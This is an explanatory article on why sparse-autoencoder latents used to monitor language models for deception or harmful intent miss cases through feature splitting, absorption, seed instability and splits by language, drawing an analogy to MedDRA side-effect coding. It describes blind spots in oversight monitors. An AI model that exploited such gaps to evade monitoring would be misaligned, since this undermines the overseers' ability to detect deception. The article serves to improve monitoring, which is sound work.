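# Signal dilution in latent-based monitors of dangerous model cognition

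## What latent-based monitors and adverse-event dictionaries do

Signal dilution is a loss of detectability caused by how evidence is sorted into categories. Evidence for one thing may be scattered over several categories, so that no single category holds enough to stand out, or it may sit in a category so broad that unrelated material obscures it. Drug-safety specialists know the problem from databases of suspected side effects. Researchers who monitor a language model's internal state for signs of deception or harmful intent face a similar problem, because a common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that state into thousands of small categories. The parallel is an analogy, so experiments on drug reports can suggest what to try on language models but don't measure anything about them.

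### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to predict what comes next. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) starts from the common hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. There are far more concepts than numbers in an activation, so the directions have to overlap a little, which is usually thought to make any single number hard to interpret.

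A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large dictionary of directions that the SAE learns in training. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, write the two steps for an activation $h$ as

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

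The vector $f(h)$ has many more entries than $h$, and each entry belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. The first equation is the encoder. For each latent it multiplies the activation by a row of weights, adds a constant, and passes the result $z$ through the function $\sigma$. In a common variant, the JumpReLU, $\sigma$ applies a threshold $\theta$ that training sets separately for each latent:

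$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1.0, and its $z$ on three successive tokens is 0.4, 2.1 and 0.9. Its outputs are 0, 2.1 and 0. The latent fires only on the second token, and its output doesn't show that $z$ nearly reached the threshold on the third.

The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds that direction to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ in proportion to how strongly it fires. A latent's encoder weights and decoder direction are separate parameters, and training does not require them to represent the same concept. This allows feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead and its decoder direction includes the general one.

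Training minimises two quantities at once. In the usual form the loss is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)|,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ fixes the price of firing. Other SAEs control the number of firing latents directly; papers call that number L0. Without some such pressure an SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and nobody could read the result. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examine has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so roughly one latent in 280 fires on a typical token.

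However, the loss contains no term for human concepts. "Deception" may match one latent, six latents or none, depending on which arrangement reconstructs activations with a low loss.

### How a latent gets its label

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly the latent fires on them, and look for what the top passages have in common. For latent 7657 in one SAE, Chanin and colleagues show passages containing "LIFT and LF-Net" and "sister Louise", and interpret the latent as detecting tokens that begin with a capital L.

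With 16,000 latents per layer, reading all the lists by hand is impractical, so researchers usually give the top passages, with the firing tokens marked, to another language model and ask for a one-line description. They can then check the description by asking a model to predict, using only that description, where the latent will fire on new text.

Either way, the label comes from the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. This list leaves out passages on which the latent should fire but doesn't, so a label can fit every passage in the list and still overstate what the latent covers.

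### From a latent to an alarm

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model and raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold. Many monitors are language models that classify the text of a prompt or response. An activation monitor instead reads the model's internal values, called activations. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the monitor can score each token as soon as the model produces it. Mallagundla and Patel list earlier activation monitors for jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), strategic deception, high-stakes interactions, and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Some operators use an activation monitor that needs little compute as a first stage and pass what it flags to a larger classifier.

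"Dangerous cognition" is a loose name for the internal processing that such monitors are meant to catch. It covers at least deception, where the model tries to make someone believe something that the model represents as false; concealment, where it leaves out something the user or overseer would want to know, such as a failed test; and intent to harm, where it plans to cause damage that its text may not yet show. These all differ from processing text about the same subjects. A model that summarises a novel about a swindler uses the concept of deception without deceiving anyone. A latent labelled "deception" may well fire on that summary, so a monitor's designer has to check for this.

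The simplest way to turn a latent into an alarm is to pick one whose label fits and set a line $\tau$ for it. The monitor flags a transcript if the latent's output passes that line on any token:

$$\max_t f_i(h_t) > \tau.$$

A single-latent monitor flags a transcript when one latent's output crosses an alarm threshold $\tau$. A grouped monitor computes its alarm from a chosen set of latents. The operator chooses $\tau$, which is separate from the threshold $\theta$ inside the SAE. Lowering $\tau$ catches more true cases and usually flags more harmless ones too. But if a single-latent monitor's latent outputs zero throughout a deceptive transcript, no $\tau$ will catch that transcript unless the monitor flags every transcript.

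To judge a monitor, testers run it on transcripts whose true status they know and count four outcomes. The counts here are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless transcripts | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 49, or about 61%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.61.

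Precision depends on how rare the true cases are. If the same monitor runs on 100,000 transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it will raise 30 correct alarms and about 2,000 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 1.5%. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore the safer figure for comparing two monitors.

The standard alternative to latent-based monitors is the linear probe, a linear classifier (typically a logistic regression) that researchers train directly on the model's activations. Training a probe requires examples already labelled as, say, deceptive or honest, whereas an SAE trains on unlabelled activations.

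### How a suspected side effect becomes a code

Once a medicine is on the market, much of what regulators learn about its harms comes from spontaneous reports. These are unsolicited messages from health professionals or consumers to a drug company, a regulator or a similar body about something that happened after somebody took a drug. The reporter only suspects that the drug caused it. The reporter describes the event in ordinary words, called the verbatim, and a trained officer translates them into standard terms before analysts count anything. The US regulator, the FDA, codes events this way in its report database, which it moved to a new system called AEMS in March 2026.

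The standard terms come from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA, which dates in its first released version from March 1999. Before that, according to MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), the handbook of the organisation that maintains the dictionary, Europe, the United States and Japan each used their own vocabularies, and many companies altered those to suit themselves. Converting data from one vocabulary to another could lose or distort it. The older vocabularies also lacked specific terms for data entry and offered few ways to retrieve what they held. MedDRA's designers wanted detail on the way in and flexible grouping on the way out, and gave it five levels. A manual by a software vendor, Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, follows the word "queasy" through them:

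| Level | What an entry is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class (SOC) | One of the 27 broadest groups | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term (HLGT) | A set of related high level terms | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High level term (HLT) | A set of related preferred terms | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term (PT) | A single medical concept | Nausea |
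| Lowest level term (LLT) | A wording close to the report | The entry for "queasy" |

The coder picks only the lowest level term, and the levels above follow automatically. Each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term. A preferred term can belong to several system organ classes. Influenza, for example, counts as both an infection and a respiratory disorder. Each preferred term has one primary class, so that a summary across all classes does not count the same event twice.

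Most screening for side effects happens at the level of preferred terms, which are narrow. Viral, bacterial, cryptococcal and aseptic meningitis each have their own term. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences counted more than 25,000 preferred terms in one recent version of MedDRA, in *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024). The level below has more than 78,000 lowest level terms, according to Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*.

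Synonyms at the bottom level do no harm, because terms such as "joint inflammation" and "arthritis" are grouped under the same preferred term, Arthritis. Problems arise when words that a patient would use interchangeably belong to different preferred terms. Garmann and colleagues describe one such case from the Norwegian registry. A person who had started a migraine medicine reported feeling down and moody, "unusually tired even though I get to sleep enough", worn out and low on energy. The researchers, working with a MedDRA trainer, chose five preferred terms for this report: depressed mood, mood swings, somnolence, fatigue and asthenia. The last three all describe some form of tiredness (somnolence is sleepiness, asthenia is weakness), but the dictionary keeps them separate. If the person had written only "tired all the time", the coder would have had to choose among them.

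A coder could place insomnia under any of 11 preferred terms (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*). The terms for one condition may not sound alike. For example, acute kidney failure may be recorded in the database as "renal impairment", "blood creatinine abnormal" (a laboratory result) or "dialysis" (a treatment) (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019, *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*).

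Coding rules do not allow coders to merge related records as they work. Coders must choose the term that most accurately reflects the report and add no information of their own, and official advice tells them not to infer a diagnosis from reported symptoms. A report that mentions only dialysis is therefore coded as dialysis. This strictness is useful because analysts can merge detailed records later but cannot recover detail that a coder discarded. Analysts do the merging as a separate step, using tools such as standardised MedDRA queries, which are expert-made lists of terms that together point to one condition.

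If nobody groups related terms, the counts are misleading. FDA guidance quoted by CIOMS tells companies to group events such as sedation, somnolence and drowsiness when they report them as side effects, "to avoid diluting or obscuring the true effect". Suppose twelve patients on a new drug report the same tiredness, coders file four reports under each of three preferred terms, and the analyst investigates only terms with at least five reports. No term reaches five, so the analyst never investigates the tiredness, even though all twelve reports are in the database and each code is defensible.

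A single-latent monitor can fail in much the same way. An SAE may represent deception through several latents, perhaps one for false figures and another for flattery, which is called feature splitting. A monitor that tracks only one of these latents will miss deception that activates only the others. Unlike a coder, who follows published rules, an SAE learns its categories in training. A monitor may also have to decide from one transcript, while an analyst can wait for more reports. In both systems, though, fine categories record each case precisely but divide up the evidence that the cases share.

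## One concept spread over several latents

In feature splitting, several latents of an SAE each fire on only part of a concept's cases. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described the effect in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early study of SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. In a smaller SAE, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger one, three latents took its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

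The term first described this comparison between a small SAE and a large one. A monitor's designer usually has only one SAE and needs to know whether it covers the concept with one latent or several. The answer depends on which concept the designer wants to detect. A designer who wants to detect base64 will find it split across several latents in the larger SAE, but one who wants to detect digits inside base64 will find the right latent there and only an overly broad one in the smaller SAE.

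### Duplicates, mixtures and compositions

Two latents are duplicates if they fire on the same tokens and add nearly the same direction. Duplicates look similar to a split concept, but leaving one latent out of a monitor loses signal only when the concept is split.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The main problem with an alarm on such a unit would be false positives. Feature absorption is a different problem, in which a general latent exists but doesn't activate on some of its cases.

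Composition is harder to separate from splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give one to each colour and one to each shape, so a blue square makes two latents fire. An SAE with nine latents can give one to each combination, so a blue square makes only one fire. Training penalises each latent that fires, so it favours the second arrangement, even though the nine latents contain no information that the six lack.

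The nine-latent SAE has latents for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" but none for "blue" alone, so anyone who wants to detect blue has to check all three. A large SAE could split deception in the same way, with one latent for deception about money and another for deception about test results. This extrapolates from a toy example, but it suggests looking for the missing parts of a concept in latents whose labels also mention a topic or setting.

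### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues test for splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They gave a model single tokens, asked for the first letter of each, and recorded the SAE's outputs at that token. For each letter they then trained a logistic regression on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights. Finally they trained an ordinary logistic regression on those $k$ alone and measured its F1 on tokens held back from training. They repeated this for every $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever one more latent raised the score enough:

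$$F_1(k+1) - F_1(k) > 0.03.$$

The threshold of 0.03 was chosen after looking at individual cases, in which a clear split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. The letter L is split this way between two latents in the same SAE, with latent 7657 for a capital L and latent 7112 for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. A probe that can use both does markedly better than a probe with only one. For the letter N, F1 hardly changes as $k$ grows, so one latent does about as well as several.

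The test can overlook small fragments of a concept. Suppose that none of the latents ever fires wrongly, so that precision is 1. If the latents found so far have recall $R$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}.$$

If the first latent covers 90% of the cases and the second covers the rest, F1 rises from 0.947 to 1, and the test detects a split. If the first covers 95%, F1 rises by only 0.026, and the test doesn't detect the split. Under this assumption, the test misses the last part of a concept whenever that part holds less than about 6% of the cases. This hardly matters for spelling, but for deception the missing 5% might be the most harmful kind. Its share also depends on which examples people chose for the test set. If they included no flattery, a latent for deceptive flattery can't raise the score.

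Adding a latent to a probe can raise F1 even if the latent covers no part of the concept, because the probe can give it a negative weight and use it to rule out false positives. A rise in F1 therefore doesn't prove that the concept is split across latents, and someone still has to read the passages on which the added latent fires.

In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, which Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma 2 2B model, splits were more frequent when fewer latents fired per token. This is consistent with the blue-square example, since a higher penalty on firing favours specific latents. The researchers don't regard splitting as a defect in itself. The parts of L remain easy to identify, and for some purposes separate latents for capital and lowercase are more useful than one. But the researchers used labelled tokens to find both parts. A designer who searches a list of labels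 for "starts with L" and stops at the first match will monitor only one of the two latents.

### Why there is no correct dictionary size

If some dictionary size gave every concept exactly one latent, a designer could use it. Leask and colleagues looked for signs of such a dictionary by testing whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They found that SAEs fall short on both completeness and atomicity.

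The completeness test moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. It mainly used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. It sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Adding a latent that had a close match in the smaller SAE usually increased the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Adding a latent without a close match usually reduced the error. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the SAE with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information that no grouping of its latents could have supplied.

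Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, where one latent combines several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The pieces of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of such pieces and asked which of five latents they came from, it chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The decomposition is rough, accounting for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

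A small SAE dictionary may lack a concept, and a large one may represent it only in latents that combine it with other concepts. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so their results don't show how common such combinations are in the dictionaries that companies train for their biggest models.

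### Different seeds, different latents

Even at one dictionary size, the way a concept is divided among latents can vary with the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched latents across each pair to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

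In an experiment that trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model with different random seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE related to word fragments. A designer who trains one SAE and finds no latent for some kind of deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because another seed might have produced such a latent.

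The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, overlapped less than SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of outputs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of the older type had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and calculated how often each latent had a similar decoder direction in the other 95 SAEs. The average was about 75%. Most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

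Unstable latents, which rarely reappeared across runs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents. But together, their directions covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so each seed seems to divide that region into latents differently.

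For monitoring, a group of latents that spans such a region might survive retraining better than any one of its members, but Gerasimov and colleagues didn't build monitors, so the idea needs a test. Their finding that unstable latents matter little may not apply to monitors, because they measured importance by average reconstruction and average prediction error over ordinary text. A monitor could need a latent for a rare kind of deception even if that latent scored close to zero on both. A latent's number and label apply only to the SAE it was trained in, so an operator who retrains the SAE has to choose the latents again.

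### Harm in eight languages

A safety concept might be split across latents by language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for such a split in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated a set of risky technology questions from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, had the models answer, and used other language models to judge each answer harmful or harmless. They then picked, for each language and layer, the five latents whose values at the end of the question best predicted a harmful answer.

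To compare two languages, they used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents two sets share divided by the number of distinct latents across both. Two sets of five that share one latent score 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. They averaged the scores over the last third of each model's layers, where the latents predicted harm best.

In Llama, no pair of languages scored above 0.081, meaning that any two shared on average less than one latent in five. In Qwen, Arabic and Russian scored 0.515, or about three in five, and both belonged to a cluster with Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese that shared many latents. English overlapped little with any other language in all three models, scoring at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. So the concept splits by language far more in some models than in others. Many designers would pick latents using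 only English prompts, but English latents carry over to other languages worst.

Low overlap between two languages' latents can overstate how much the languages differ, because different latents may have similar decoder directions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also compared the directions, and English was still isolated. Its average similarity to any other language in Llama's late layers was at most 0.091. In Llama and Gemma, the languages had the most in common in the middle layers, so a designer may have to choose between a middle layer, where languages share more latents, and a later one, where the latents predict harm better.

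The researchers acknowledge that five latents per language is a small selection. If a dozen latents predict harm about equally well, chance will determine which five rank highest, and two languages could look more different than they are. The latents in this study also predict whether the model will give a harmful answer, which is different from deception. The overlap figures don't measure the recall that an English monitor would have in Hindi.

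### What the work on neurons changes

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In autumn 2026 several groups argued that this view of neurons was too pessimistic. If they are right, a monitor could read the model's neurons directly and avoid the arbitrary divisions of an SAE, though a single concept might still be split across several neurons.

The boldest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats the positive and negative outputs of each neuron as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing,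 for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

Cammarata's colleagues support a more careful version of the claim with experiments on another Qwen model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They add that some neurons are polysemantic.

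In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Someone who looked only at what makes it fire could mistake it for a mixture of two concepts.

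A monitor's designer needs to know how many neurons represent a given concept. The findings above don't settle this, because they concern how many concepts each neuron represents, and a network in which every neuron represented exactly one concept could still have forty neurons for deception. The same studies found many cases of one concept spread over several neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, one neuron represented many kinds of car, and in larger ones it split into neurons for many specific cars. No SAE was involved, so splitting can't be only a by-product of SAE training. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

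*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, is less directly relevant. In it, inneratom-ai counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay nearly the same. The count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of all neurons fell. The count covers everything the model does on a token, so it doesn't show how many neurons serve any one concept. The reply also didn't test Cammarata's 90% figure.

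Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training a classifier. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

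## General latents that fall silent on specific cases

A monitor can include every latent that an SAE has split a concept into and still miss cases because of feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general latent outputs zero on some of its own cases because a more specific latent fires there and adds the general direction itself. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". Someone who finds a latent for capital L after a split can guess that there may be another for lowercase l, but someone who finds a "starts with S" latent has no similar clue that "short" is the word to check.

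### Why training rewards the gap

Absorption arises when one concept implies another. The token "short" starts with S, as do many other tokens, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. Suppose the model represents the parent and child by perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, each of length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation contains $p$ alone, $p + c$, or neither direction.

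In the simplest arrangement, one latent represents $p$ and another represents $c$. On $p + c$, both fire with an output of 1 and reconstruct the input perfectly. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the outputs (their L1 norm), is 2. If the second latent's decoder direction is instead $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1, that latent can reconstruct $p + c$ exactly on its own with an output of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty falls by about 0.59.

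The parent latent then has to stay at zero on $p + c$, or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p - c$ do this:

$$(p - c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The parent latent now fires when the parent occurs alone and outputs exactly zero when the child is present.

| Activation | Tidy: parent latent, child latent | Penalty | Absorbed: parent latent, merged latent | Penalty |
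|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| $p + c$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The parent latent's decoder direction is still $p$, so a designer who checks only that direction will find nothing wrong. The passages where the latent fires most strongly will also look right.

Training can reach this arrangement in small steps. Chanin and colleagues consider encoder weights of $p - \delta c$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and prove that the penalty keeps falling as $\delta$ increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the merged decoder direction grow longer than 1, so the penalty on $p + c$ falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must keep length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also keeps falling as $\delta$ increases, from 2 to 1.41.

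Training also favors absorption in SAEs without an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, merging two latents frees a slot for another, which can improve the reconstruction elsewhere. An SAE of this kind showed clear absorption in a small experiment with twelve artificial concepts.

### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They represented four concepts as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and built each sample by adding the directions of the concepts present. The first concept appeared in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents, one for each concept, on 100 million samples.

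When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made the second concept occur only together with the first, still in 5% of all samples. The latent for the first concept stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the decoder direction of the second concept's latent became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The latents for the other two concepts were unaffected.

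The child is present in 5 of every 25 samples that contain the parent, and the parent latent does not fire on those 5. Its recall as a detector is therefore 80%, although it never fires wrongly. If four such children each occurred in a separate 5% of samples, the parent latent's recall would fall to 20%.

Real concepts are less regular, so the researchers also tested less regular versions of the set-up. In one variant, the parent's strength varied from sample to sample. With the child present, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 when the parent had its normal strength of 1.0, 0.12 at a strength of 0.9, and zero at 0.75. In another variant, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. The parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone.

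The researchers call this weakened firing partial absorption. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the case at 0.67 and miss the one at 0.22. A lower threshold could still catch the second case, but lowering it would not help if the latent output zero.

### The word "short"

The clearest case of absorption in a real model comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues set the first-letter task with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", omitting the answer ("T") for the model to fill in. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word whose first letter the model had to name.

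Latent 6510 in this SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model can name it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

The researchers compared latent 1085's decoder direction with the probe's to see whether the latent had taken over the S direction. The cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

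Similarity alone doesn't prove that the model uses that component. The researchers therefore ablated the latents one at a time, setting each one's output to zero, and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

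Latent 1085 might have mattered for some other reason, since it presumably also carries the meaning of "short". To test this, the researchers removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe direction and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, which indicates that the model's ability to name the S had depended on that small component.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that even a cosine similarity of 0.12 can matter. Suppose the child's part of the activation is five times as strong as the parent's, giving $p + 5c$. Two separate latents then incur a sparsity penalty of 6, while one merged latent incurs $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10. The reduction of 0.90 is larger than the 0.59 for equal strengths, although the merged direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with $p$. A strong child can therefore absorb a parent completely even when its decoder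 direction hardly resembles the parent's.

### Measuring how often it happens

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the analysis of "short" into a procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with the k-sparse test for splitting, so that ordinary splits don't count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens on which all the main latents output zero although the linear probe correctly recognises the letter. If there are more than 200, take 200 at random.
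3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The result is a rate for each letter:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of true positives of the linear probe}}.$$

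As a made-up example, suppose the probe correctly recognises 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents are silent on 120 of them. If 80 of those 120 pass the last step, the rate is 8%. The other 40 are also misses, but their cause is unknown, so the rate isn't the same as the share of cases that a monitor would lose.

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They say any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should give much the same result.

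*A Is for Absorption* describes its absorption rate as a conservative estimate. The rate leaves out cases where several latents share the parent's direction, because no single latent has a clearly larger effect than the others. It also leaves out partial absorption, where the main latents still fire weakly. The method works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26. By about layer 18, the model has copied the information about the first letter from the word to the position where it writes its answer, so ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer. Absorption probably continues in later layers, but this method can't detect it there.

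Even so, absorption appeared in every language-model SAE the researchers tested, including those they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate varied widely between letters, and it rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Both trends fit the derivation, because a wider SAE has room for more specific latents, and an SAE that allows fewer latents per token gains more from merging two of them.

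Making the SAE less sparse reduces absorption but tends to lower precision. The best latent for a letter tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents fired per token, and the reverse when many fired. No SAE's best latent matched the linear probe. The best setting also differed from letter to letter, so an operator can't choose one level of sparsity that suits every concept.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, changed the measure so that it also covers partial and shared absorption. They dropped the ablations, which makes the score usable at every layer. Instead they calculate how much of the probe direction $w$ each firing latent adds to the reconstruction. For a latent with output $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, that is $a_i\, d_i \cdot w$. The score for a token is the share that comes from latents other than the main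 ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot w}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot w + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot w}.$$

If the main latents add 1 unit of the S direction to the reconstruction and other latents add 3, the token scores 0.75. A token scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole direction. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

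The broader metric may count some harmless overlap as absorption. In the published settings, any other latent that adds a positive amount of the probe direction, however small, counts as absorbing, and the metric includes no ablation to test whether the model uses it. An SAE's score is therefore best compared with the scores of other SAEs for the same model and layer.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs at widths from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in all seven, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. They trained every SAE for the same number of steps, so the wider ones had less training for their size, which might explain some of the trend.

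### SAE designs that reduce absorption

A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested blocks of latents, the largest being the full dictionary, and each block has to reconstruct the activation without help from latents outside it. If the first, smallest block contains the parent latent but not the child's, that block's squared error on $p + c$ rises from 1 to 2 when the parent latent doesn't fire, because the block then misses all of $p + c$ instead of only $c$. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a toy model like the one above, a standard SAE absorbed the parent concept and a Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

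The protection depends on which block contains the general latent. Training fills the first block with whatever best reconstructs ordinary text. In one recent comparison, that block held 2,048 of 65,536 latents. A latent for "starts with S" may well be among them, since so many tokens begin with S. Deception is much rarer in ordinary text, so a general latent for it might appear only in a later block, next to the specific latents that can absorb it. This is an inference from the design and would need to be checked in a trained SAE.

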